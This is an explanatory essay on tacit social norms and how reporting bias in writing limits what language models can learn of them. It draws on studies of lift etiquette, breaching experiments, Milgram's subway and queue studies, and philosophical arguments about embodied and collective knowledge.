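# Tacit social norms and what language models can learn of them from text

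## What tacit social norms are and why people rarely write them down

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people uphold by approving or disapproving of one another's conduct. Some norms are written down in etiquette books, office handbooks and notices on library doors. Many more are tacit, meaning that people follow and enforce them but seldom state them, and sometimes could not if asked. One example is where to stand in a lift, which Lee Gray, a historian of lifts, described in a radio interview carried by BTPM (2012). Someone riding alone stands near the middle. When a second person steps in, the first moves to a corner or at least shifts to leave a polite gap. Four passengers take the four corners, a fifth stands in the centre, and with a sixth the lift begins to feel crowded. Most people who have worked in a tall building will recognise this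 pattern, though very few will have read about it.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from writing. If people leave tacit social norms out of their writing, it is not obvious how a model could learn them, and researchers disagree about whether it can. The answer depends largely on what kind of thing a norm is and why people don't write it down.

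### Two expectations

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of what people expect and prefer. A rule R is a social norm for a type of situation S in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow R in S on two conditions. Each person must expect that enough others follow R (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). The second belief is enough for some people, while others must also think that a breach might bring a sanction, which is any reaction that marks the breach, from a raised eyebrow to exclusion from the group. Bicchieri and Sontuoso later restate the two expectations in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* as a belief that people will behave in a certain way and a belief that they think one ought to.

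The key word is "conditional". Bicchieri's contrast is with brushing one's teeth, a shared habit that nearly everybody follows each morning and that she would keep up whatever others did. But the passenger who moves to the corner of a lift would soon feel foolish there in a country where strangers rode huddled together in the middle, and he might well stop doing it.

Bicchieri uses "social norm" more narrowly than most people do. She reserves it for rules that require some sacrifice to follow, such as sharing fairly or returning a favour. She classes etiquette as "conventions", which people follow mostly because they want to do as others do. This distinction matters little for what gets written down, so the everyday sense, which covers both, is more useful here.

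Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. The two usually coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Rebekah Rousi, then a doctoral student in cognitive science, took 30 lift rides in two of the tallest office buildings in Adelaide. According to Popular Science's *Why We Stand Where We Do In An Elevator*, she found that senior men tended to go to the back, with younger men in front of them and women of all ages in front of the men. This shows what people do, but not whether anybody would mind if a young woman stood at the back. The pattern is a norm in the full sense only if somebody would mind.

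A norm can also be in force without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri retells a case from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help and leave them owing a favour. An observer who only counted favours returned would have seen few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though they worked at night because of that norm.

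People also misjudge what others approve of. When researchers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, every landlord said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. So people can sincerely describe a norm they live under and still be wrong about what others approve of.

### Five reasons for silence

The most obvious reason people don't write a norm down is that everyone already knows it. Someone who emails a visitor directions to a ninth-floor office will mention the street, the entrance and perhaps the broken intercom. The email will not tell the visitor to face the elevator doors, not sit on the floor and get out at the ninth floor. The writer knows that the visitor knows all this, and spelling it out would be faintly insulting.

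Other norms concern distance, gaze and timing, for which ordinary language has few exact words. The anthropologist Edward Hall gave figures for some of them in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). He observed and interviewed mostly middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, and described four zones around a person. Intimate distance ran to about 18 inches (45 centimetres), personal distance, for friends, to about 4 feet (1.2 metres), and social distance to about 12 feet (3.7 metres). Public distance lay beyond that. He did not claim that the figures were universal. He had earlier described conversations between people from different countries in which one kept stepping closer to reach a comfortable distance while the other kept backing away for the same reason. Each felt that the other was standing at the wrong distance, but neither could have said what the right one was.

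In a full lift, strangers stand as close together as the Americans Hall described stood only with intimates. Mark van Vuuren, a communication researcher at the University of Twente, explains the resulting awkwardness in U-Today's *Everyday Science* as a conflict between two routines: people say nothing to strangers they meet only briefly, yet in a lift they are close enough to touch. Passengers handle this largely by choosing where to look. In Adelaide, Rousi saw men watching the monitors or looking in the side mirrors. Probably none of them would write down a rule against staring, but a passenger who turned round and stared at the others would quickly discover that there is one.

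People can put some norms into words but avoid doing so because it would be rude or would undo the norm. A host who wants the guests to go home collects the glasses and mentions having to get up early. Telling them to leave would convey the same information but spoil the evening. Among many friends, a gift calls for a later one of roughly similar worth, but a giver who said so when handing it over would turn the gift into a loan.

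Tacit norms also have exceptions. Strangers in a lift do not normally talk to each other, but they do when someone cannot reach the buttons, the lift stops between floors, or one of them has a puppy. Two colleagues who ride together may chat, though perhaps not about a third colleague's salary while others are in the lift. A person who tried to write the norm out in full would have to add all of this, and would still miss situations that had not come up yet. The Society Pages' *How to exit an elevator* quotes the sociologist John Heritage on Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people keep everyday life orderly. According to Heritage, Garfinkel accepted that rules matter but held that how people interpret and apply them is "a matter of mutual negotiation". A written norm is therefore shorthand, and it works because the reader already knows roughly how to fill it in. People have long disputed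 whether any list of rules could work without such a reader, and the dispute returns when they try to write norms down for machines.

The last reason is that the people who hold a norm may never have noticed it. Bicchieri describes two ways people reach a decision. They may weigh the options and choose, or features of the situation may call up a default rule from memory, which they follow without reflection. She thinks the literature has neglected the second. On her account, the beliefs and preferences behind the rule are real, but people become aware of them only when something challenges them. Her example is a man who habitually tells the truth. If asked whether he would continue in a world where everybody lied, he may well say no. He had probably never thought about it before, so he had no occasion to mention that his honesty was conditional.

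The five reasons do not all leave the same gap in the written record. People can still write about a norm that is too rude to state in company. For example, a host who would never tell her guests to go may describe them at length to her sister the next morning. But a norm that nobody has noticed has no chance of being mentioned until somebody breaks it.

### Breaking a norm in order to see it

Because people cannot list the assumptions they rely on, Garfinkel studied those assumptions in the 1960s by violating them and watching what happened. Sociologists call these studies breaching experiments, although Garfinkel thought of them as demonstrations, since they had no control group and tested no causal claim.

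The best known took place in his students' homes. According to Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, each student was told to behave at home like a lodger for between 15 minutes and an hour. They were to be polite and circumspect, use formal forms of address, avoid anything personal and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students could not go through with it. In the other households, some families were bewildered or embarrassed, and others were angry. They demanded to know what was the matter and whether the student was ill. Explaining the exercise afterwards restored order but not always good humour. One student's sister asked for no more such experiments, adding, "We're not rats, you know."

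An etiquette manual would have praised the students' behavior, but they had broken a norm that nobody in those households had ever needed to state: family members should be familiar with one another, help themselves from the fridge and interrupt. In a companion exercise, Garfinkel had students ask friends to clarify ordinary remarks. When one friend asked how someone's girlfriend was feeling, the student asked whether he meant physically or mentally. The friend became irritated and soon asked whether the student was sick.

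Stanley Milgram, the psychologist already notorious for his obedience experiments, made the method quantitative. His mother-in-law had complained that nobody offered her a seat on the New York subway, and he wondered what would have happened if she had asked for one. Every rider knows that seats there go to whoever gets to them first, and riders ordinarily have no reason to mention it. For the New York Times article *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, Luo (2004) tracked down the former graduate students whom Milgram sent into the subway in the spring of 1972. Ten of them worked in pairs, with one asking for seats and the other observing. They did 14 trials each and used four ways of asking.

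| How the student asked | Share of riders who gave up the seat or moved over |
|---|---|
| "Excuse me. May I have your seat?", with no reason | 68% (of 41 riders) |
| The same request in a written note | about 50% |
| After the rider had overheard the student wondering aloud whether it would be all right to ask | 42% |
| With the reason that it was hard to read a book standing up | 38% |

These are Luo's figures. Other accounts of the study agree on the 68 per cent but give the higher of the last two results to the book and the lower to the overheard question. Either way, a feeble reason got fewer riders to stand than no reason. The online magazine Slate summed this up by saying that the more justification riders heard, the less likely they were to stand. The experimenters' explanation was that riders who heard no reason supplied one themselves, usually that the person must be ill, and so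 no longer saw the request as a breach. Riders who were given the book as the reason could not do this.

The study's evidence for a norm against asking for seats came mostly from how hard the askers found it, since two thirds of the New York riders they asked gave up their seats. The first volunteer had promised 20 trials but completed only 14 because he found it too difficult. When Milgram tried it himself, he froze. "The words seemed lodged in my trachea", he recalled, and when a man finally stood up for him, he felt he had to look unwell enough to deserve the seat. One former student told Luo that she had been afraid she would vomit. When two reporters repeated the exercise in 2004, 13 of 15 riders gave up their seats, and the reporters found asking about as hard as the students had. This inner resistance can apparently sustain a norm for 30 years with hardly anyone needing to state it.

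Milgram later led a study in which students cut into 129 waiting lines at ticket counters, betting parlours and similar places in New York. Somebody objected in 54 per cent of the lines when there was one intruder and in 91 per cent when there were two. When two accomplices of the experimenters stood directly behind a single intruder and did nothing, somebody objected in only 5 per cent of the lines, although the people further back lost just as much time. They seem to have assumed that objecting was up to whoever stood next in line, which is a second tacit norm, about who enforces the norm against cutting in.

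### How people learn what nobody tells them

Children learn most of these norms by watching others and being corrected. A parent tells a child that it is rude to stare, and the child does it a little less the next time. Adults who move abroad learn the same way, but the people around them are less patient. Bicchieri points out that prohibitions are especially hard for them to learn, because there is nothing to see when people comply. A newcomer can watch a street all day without learning that people there avoid staring at passers-by, since they look just like people who aren't interested. The newcomer may also not notice that people there don't touch an acquaintance while talking. Nobody has codified such rules, she writes, so newcomers have to find them by trial and error.

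The corrections are also mostly wordless. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a field study by Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone of how passers-by react to littering. In Switzerland, nearly half of the breaches drew some response. Passers-by showed quiet disapproval in a quarter of cases, such as by shaking their heads or muttering to a friend. They tidied up in 13 per cent and intervened directly in only 10 per cent. In New York, about a third of breaches drew a reaction, and passers-by intervened directly in 4 per cent of cases. If a head-shake is the usual penalty even for littering, which laws and signs discourage, then a person who stands slightly too close in a lift can expect less, such as a half-step back or a glance at the floor numbers. Someone who is present can learn from a half-step, but people are unlikely to write about it afterwards.

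### Learning from the written record

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Over trillions of tokens, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. Many current models also train on images. But in the first and broadest stage, a norm can shape a model only by making some words likelier than others. The norm about the corners of a lift does this if people joke about it, complain of a breach or describe one in a novel. If nobody wrote anything that depended on the norm, a model could predict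 text perfectly and have no trace of it. It isn't clear that the later stages would supply what was missing, because the people who compare answers are reacting to words on a screen. They can mark an answer down for being curt, but they can't observe physical behaviour such as standing too close.

How much this matters depends on whether one wants a model to state a norm when asked, follow it during another task when nobody has mentioned it, or work out the norms of an unfamiliar group from how its members react. People often have one of these abilities without another. Milgram's students had followed the subway norm for years without putting it into words, while a traveller who has memorised a guidebook's chapter on manners can still offend his hosts. A model that answers questions about etiquette well has shown only the first ability, and the other two need separate tests.

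## How writing distorts the picture of ordinary life

Long before chatbots, researchers tried to give computers common sense by using programs to count the claims that appeared in large collections of text. They mostly assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* showed how badly this assumption can fail. Their example was Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world. From the same texts, it had learned almost a million times that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen.

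Reporting bias is the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. It also affected hand-built systems such as Cyc, a database of common sense that its makers typed in over many years. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people in it from that period were famous.

### What a trillion words contain

To show the bias in how writing reports actions and events, Gordon and Van Durme looked up words and phrases in a Google collection drawn from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

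| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" appears in text nearly four times as often as "breathed", although most people breathe about 20,000 times a day and never murder anyone. "Inhaled" appears almost six times as often as "exhaled", perhaps because people inhale smoke and other things worth mentioning. Writers describe people as late 15 times as often as on time.

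These counts are crude. A count of "breathed" misses "took a breath", and a count of "was on time" misses "arrived punctually". The comparison between murder and breathing also reverses in the claims that Knext extracted, where breathing leads by 41,215 to 16,890, partly because it discarded any murder without a stated victim. But the result for lateness and punctuality, the pair in the table closest to a social norm, is much stronger there. Knext extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and only 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

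Crashes make a better test because governments count them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed once every 122,209 miles, cars once every 387,562 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles. Yet the web text contained 603,933 mentions of plane crashes and only 269,158 of motorcycle crashes, or about 7,300 mentions for each of that year's 83 plane crashes and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. Many of the mentions must concern other years and countries, so neither ratio means much alone, but the gap between them is far too large for that to explain.

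People also prefer to write about winning. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, though most races have at least as many losers as winners. Embarrassment about losing cannot fully explain this, because neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" together occur only 22,512 times.

### Why people leave out the expected

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what people mention. The most important for norms is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of what they say. For example, they are more likely to mention that a pencil is blue than that it is yellow, or that a man has one leg than that he has two.

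This follows from a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect one another to observe certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. He compared it to mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. *Bias in Text*, a set of lecture slides by Rudinger (2017), gives an example of an answer with too little information. A student asked what she is doing could truthfully reply that she is breathing and occasionally blinking.

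Grice had doubts about the second part of the maxim, since saying too much might merely waste time. But he also noted that it may mislead hearers, because they will look for a point in the extra information. His best-known example involves a norm. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has stayed out of prison, as nearly all bank employees do, but the hearer is likely to conclude that he is the type to be tempted by other people's money.

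Mentioning that someone followed a norm can imply that they usually don't, which gives people a stronger reason than boredom to leave ordinary compliance out. If a guest wrote that his host had not stolen anything from his coat, readers would start to wonder whether the host was honest. *Hey, guess what* (2026) discusses a milder case. When a speaker says that a woman thanked her boss and adds that she meant it, listeners may infer that she doesn't usually mean it.

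Experiments on simpler descriptions support the hypothesis. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) asked people to describe objects that others could identify without being told the colour. Speakers mentioned the colour more often when it was less typical of the object.

Gordon and Van Durme's second hypothesis is that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising. A report of a forest fire will give the number of people killed and homes burned, but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. This should make some norms much more visible than others. People describe weddings and funerals at length, including the parts where everyone did what was expected, but they rarely describe a trip in a lift this way.

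Their third hypothesis is that people don't mention trivial things, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep, even when they are unusual. Many small breaches of norms, such as standing slightly too close to someone in a lift, are also unusual but trivial.

The bias also depends on the type of writing. Sports pages over-report matches, and business papers over-report mergers. Etiquette columns state norms outright, and a novelist may describe a glance or a silence that a reporter would leave out. What a reader can learn about norms therefore depends on the mix of texts.

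Finally, Gordon and Van Durme proposed that people hardly ever state some knowledge in text because they are born with it or learn it by interacting with the world before they can talk. For example, people rarely write that solid objects keep their shape or that you can't grab what is out of reach. Norms about how long to look at a stranger may be partly like this. Gordon and Van Durme thought programs could still recover some unstated knowledge from what writers take for granted. They presented all five hypotheses to encourage further study and did not test them.

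### From the world to the page

Rudinger describes the task of learning from text as an inference problem: the reader sees the text and has to work out the world behind it. To do this, the reader needs to know how people choose what to write about. The simplest way to express that choice is a mention rate, the chance that somebody writes about an event of a given kind when it happens. Then, for any kind of event:

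share in text ∝ share in the world × mention rate

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The percentage for each kind of event is its product divided by the sum of all the products.

Suppose that in 1,000 queues, 990 are orderly and 10 have a queue-jumper. Suppose also that people write about one orderly queue in 10,000 and about one in 10 of those with a queue-jumper. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

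- Orderly queues: 990 × 1/10,000 = 0.099 written accounts
- Queues with a queue-jumper: 10 × 1/10 = 1 written account
- Share of accounts with a queue-jumper: 1 ÷ 1.099 ≈ 91%

Queue-jumpers appear in 1 per cent of the queues and about 91 per cent of the accounts. Reading more accounts does not help, because ten times as many queues would produce ten times as many accounts of both kinds. Nor can a reader tell from the percentage alone that anything is wrong. If people wrote about all queues equally often and queue-jumpers really appeared in 91 per cent of them, the accounts would show the same proportion. (Whether language models repeat such distortions in their answers is a separate question, which experiments have to settle.)

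The result is also sensitive to the fraction of orderly queues that people write about, which is very small and would be hard to measure. If people wrote about one orderly queue in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the share of accounts with a queue-jumper would fall from 91 to about 50 per cent.

The formula assumes that each event produces at most one account, but a plane crash can produce thousands. For such events, the mention rate has to be defined as the average number of accounts per event, which can be well above one. The formula also ignores fiction, which presumably contains many of the murders described on the web.

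Mention rates can differ more than a thousandfold, as figures for causes of death show. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many people died from each of 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned those causes. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and 7 per cent of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000.

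A cause's share of the coverage divided by its share of the deaths measures how often it is mentioned per death, relative to the average for all 15 causes. This ratio is about a tenth for heart disease in the New York Times, so terrorism gets far more than a thousand times as many mentions per death as heart disease. Part of this gap comes from continued coverage of old attacks. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics.

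### What happens to norms

Unlike a death, which is a plain fact, a norm involves both what people do and what they approve of. There is some evidence that talk about what people do is skewed in the same direction as in the queue example. The psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and his colleagues sent surveys to the phones of 1,252 people in the United States and Canada at five random times a day for three days. According to Science News, the participants said they committed moral acts more often than immoral ones, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about someone else's bad behaviour as about good behaviour.

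People may flatter themselves about their own conduct, but Koleva (2014) points out in *Some good news about everyday moral life* that the participants also received more good acts than bad, which is harder to attribute to vanity. Many of these good acts were presumably kindnesses that somebody noticed. Writing probably records routine behavior, such as waiting one's turn in line, even less often.

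People evidently tell others about a large share of the breaches that bother them. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 people in the Netherlands report behaviour they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper over two weeks. By the time of the daily report, participants had told somebody else about the behaviour in 44 per cent of cases. This is close to a mention rate for breaches in speech, and the rate for writing is surely lower. The study covered only breaches that participants thought worth reporting to a researcher, and it gives no matching figure for good behaviour because it did not ask about any.

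Text gives a more accurate picture of what people approve of than of how they behave. Someone who writes that "some idiot pushed in at the bakery" reports a breach and condemns it in the same sentence. A reader who knew about queues only from such complaints would greatly overestimate how often people push in, but would be right that others object. The rare account of an orderly queue, perhaps by an admiring tourist, also suggests that people approve of queuing. The proportion of the two kinds of account therefore matters a great deal for estimating how often people comply, but much less for working out what they think is right.

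Text can still mislead about how strongly people disapprove. People who don't mind a queue-jumper have little reason to write about it. In Milgram's queue experiments, nobody objected in nearly half the lines with a single intruder, and in ordinary life those lines would probably go unrecorded. Readers may also overestimate the outrage in what they read. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how much moral outrage they felt about what they had posted, and showed the messages to other people, who consistently saw more outrage than the users had reported.

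Writing also tends to leave out the exceptions people make to norms. When people in a queue let a man with a screaming toddler go to the front, nobody is angry and everyone soon forgets it. A norm that people apply with some generosity may therefore look stricter in writing than it is.

Norms that people almost always follow are especially hard to learn from text, because people complain when a norm is broken but don't write about it when it is kept. If only one queue in a million had a queue-jumper, there would be almost no complaints to learn from. Similarly, hardly anyone sits on the floor of a crowded lift, so hardly anyone complains about it.

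### Taboo, politeness and wrong guesses about other people

All this assumes that people will write about a breach when it annoys them. They may not if the subject is taboo. Someone who objects to how a colleague behaves in the office toilets has to mention the toilets in order to complain. A taboo therefore lowers the mention rate for breaches as well as for compliance, and removes much of the evidence that complaints would otherwise provide. Anonymous forums make up for some of this loss, but they over-represent the kind of people who post on them.

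Politeness affects whose breaches of norms people report. *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip* describes an employee who says nothing to a friend about a colleague because she wants the friend to see her as someone who doesn't talk behind people's backs. The norm against gossip hides breaches of other norms. In the Dutch study, participants were less likely to gossip about offenders whose welfare they valued, and more likely to confront them. They gossiped more and confronted less when the offender had more power than they did. If writing follows the same pattern, it will contain plenty about rude strangers and bad bosses, and too little about the small offences that friends settle in private.

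Politeness can also lead people to express approval they don't feel. Grice noted that people normally observe other maxims besides his own, such as "Be polite". Following that maxim often conflicts with saying what one believes. Someone who is given a vase they find ugly will still praise it in the thank-you letter. The letter is good evidence that people should thank one another for presents, but it doesn't reliably show which presents they like.

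The most serious distortion comes when most people privately hold one view but believe most others hold the opposite, and so keep quiet or act against their own opinion. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Oregon landlords who misjudged one another were a mild case. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured a stronger one in Saudi Arabia.

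Researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area, and surveyed them anonymously. In the survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered a prize for the best guess of how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The average participant knew half the others in his group.

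The men might have given the researchers the answer they thought respectable. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men in which some said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the statement about women put support at 80 per cent, against 82 per cent when the researchers asked directly. So the private support seems to have been real.

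In a further survey of 703 men in 2020, actual support was 84 per cent, but the men's average guess was 56 per cent. Fifty-nine per cent said that they and their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed the subject. The average gap between guess and truth was 40 percentage points among men who discussed it very rarely and 4 points among those who discussed it very often. The researchers caution that this is a correlation. Silence may keep people ignorant of one another's views, but a man who wrongly thinks his friends are conservative also has a reason to stay silent.

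The Riyadh study measured conversation, not writing, but a man who won't tell his friends what he thinks is unlikely to publish it under his own name. Where this happens, text will record the opinion that people believe is common and understate the one they hold. The text may still be a fair guide to the norm in force, because by Bicchieri's definition a norm depends on what people think others expect of them, and in Riyadh those beliefs affected what the men did.

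Such text would not show how easily the norm could change. Bursztyn and colleagues told half the men in the hotel how their group had really answered, then offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing up their wives for a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of the men who had been told chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

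*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation, but its results were markedly different for questions about how women's work affects family life. In research that the University of Erfurt (2026) described, people underestimated some kinds of public engagement with climate change and overestimated others. A reader who suspects that a text misstates what people privately think therefore cannot correct it by assuming that they are always more liberal, or more concerned, than they say.

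## The case that text is not enough

Reporting bias would vanish if people wrote about everything as often as it happened. Some philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists think that even such a record would lack part of what it takes to know a norm. They have two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that a language model has no body, and the other is that it does not belong to the group whose norms the text describes.

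### A reader without a body

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists have no idea how they stay upright, so Polanyi worked it out. When the bicycle tips to one side, the rider steers towards that side, along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of tilt α:

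r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed at the same tilt must steer a curve four times as wide to stay balanced. This rule has been in print for decades, but it doesn't help beginners, who would fall before they finished the calculation.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s, when programmers were trying to write down the rules that experts follow. He argued that rules are mostly for beginners. An instructor tells a learner driver to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear when the engine sounds right, usually without noticing. Dreyfus also applied the idea to a social norm. In *Being-in-the-World* (1991), his commentary on Martin Heidegger, he points out that people learn how far to stand from strangers, colleagues and friends by imitating their parents. The parents couldn't teach it, because they don't know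 that they are following a pattern.

Dreyfus's own record shows the risk of inferring how a machine could acquire an ability from how people acquire it. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters took in the board as a whole, while programs could only work through moves and countermoves, which soon become too numerous for any machine. He may have been right about grandmasters, but programs won without seeing the board that way. They needed only to look a little further ahead than before and have some way of scoring the positions they reached.

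In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument about meaning. They imagine two English speakers stuck on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but in time it becomes good at predicting how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

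Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might at first keep up the evening small talk, since such messages mostly serve to keep two people company. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it turned out. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, though it might get away with praising the idea. Finally a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from the sticks she has. The octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. They conclude that a system which sees only the expressions cannot learn that relation.

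When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots can now advise on bears at length because people have written a lot about them, whereas the octopus in the thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from. The octopus's small talk is more relevant here, because being pleasant company by telegraph is also a norm, and by Bender and Koller's own account the octopus could follow it.

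In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk and colleagues (2020) broadened the argument to what a language learner needs. They say communication works because speakers share an experience of the world. They write that "you can't learn language from the radio" and regard the internet as the modern radio. The paper sorts what a learner can draw on into five levels: a limited collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and social interaction. Most research on language at the time was at the internet level.

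Later work puts more weight on the body itself. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that the body does more than collect information, because it shapes how a creature perceives, learns and forms abstractions. *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023) starts from the observation that children learn language among the people and objects it refers to, rather than from text. By seven months, they can follow a parent's gaze to see what the parent is looking at.

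For norms, the argument from the body runs as follows:

1. To know some norms is partly to be able to act on them, for example by standing at the right distance or looking away at the right moment.
2. People learn this by perceiving and moving among others, and cannot put most of it into words.
3. A reader cannot recover from writing what the writers could not put into words.
4. A model trained only on text has nothing but writing to learn from.
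5. So such a model does not fully know these norms.

The argument rests almost entirely on the claim about what a reader can recover, which is false in general. Few English speakers could say why "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but almost everything they write follows the rule, and language models have learned it from their writing. The claim is more plausible for distance, gaze and timing. Word order is part of the text itself, but distance appears only when a writer mentions it, and then vaguely. A novelist will write that a man stood too close, but hardly ever that he stood 40 centimetres away.

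The claim that knowing a norm includes being able to act on it matters mainly for robots. A chatbot has no body, so it can lack the skill of keeping an appropriate distance from people without ever breaking that norm.

If the argument is right, models should make mistakes about quantities that people sense rather than name, such as how long a look can last before it becomes a stare, or how long a pause can last before the other person wonders what is wrong. A model's answers should reflect that a limit exists but be vague or wrong about where it lies. Models should not have this problem with the wording of a condolence letter.

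Images would help with some of this, because they show where people stand. But photographs have their own reporting bias, since people squeeze together for the camera. Video would add timing and reactions such as the half-step back. If models trained on plenty of video still misjudged distances, a defender of the argument could say that they had only observed people and had never had to choose a distance themselves. This is the difference between perception and embodiment in Bisk and colleagues' list. In that case, long deployment among people might help a robot, but it would do little for a chatbot that still received only text.

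### Knowledge that people borrow

Collins, who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks the body gets too much attention. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he set out to "demote the body and promote society" (quoted in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book). He divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and finds only the collective kind mysterious.

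Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that someone else needs it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of a gas laser that scientists were learning to build around 1970. Those who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. They could do this without knowing that the wire's length mattered. Later the reason became widely understood, and people wrote it down.

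Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks scientists can in principle explain this too. On his view, Polanyi's rule for balancing is useless to cyclists only because of how human bodies happen to work. He mentions cycling on the Moon, where a tipping bicycle would fall more slowly and give the rider more time to think.

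The same cyclist needs collective tacit knowledge to ride in traffic. She has to judge whether a driver is waving her through or waving to a friend, and what flashing headlights mean in the country where she is riding. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes Collins as saying that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, because it belongs to the group. His main example is language, where no individual decides what counts as correct. He thinks nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he leaves open that some genius may do it tomorrow.

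On this scheme, a norm that people leave unwritten because it is too obvious or too rude to state is only relationally tacit, and text could in principle contain it. The deeper difficulty is applying a norm in situations nobody has described. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a person can perform by repeating the same movement, with a greeting, which has to change with the occasion. A greeting used in the wrong place may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness.

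Taber doubts that collective knowledge has to stay tacit. He argues that if people can pick up the cues to what is appropriate, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins answers that the knowledge is located in society, not in the individuals a programmer might question. Neither was discussing language models, which might pick up the cues without anybody having identified them.

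(Some of the disagreement about whether models have tacit knowledge is verbal. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire it in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which concerns the causes inside a system that explain its behaviour. Collins could agree and still deny that they have the collective kind.)

Collins's 2024 paper applies his view to chatbots. Children learn their native speech and their first moral concepts at home, from a few people who call the same thing by the same name every day. He calls this primary socialisation, and school and work later build on it. A language model, which he describes as "born into a body of text", skips this first stage and starts with writing, at a point most of the way through what a child learns at school.

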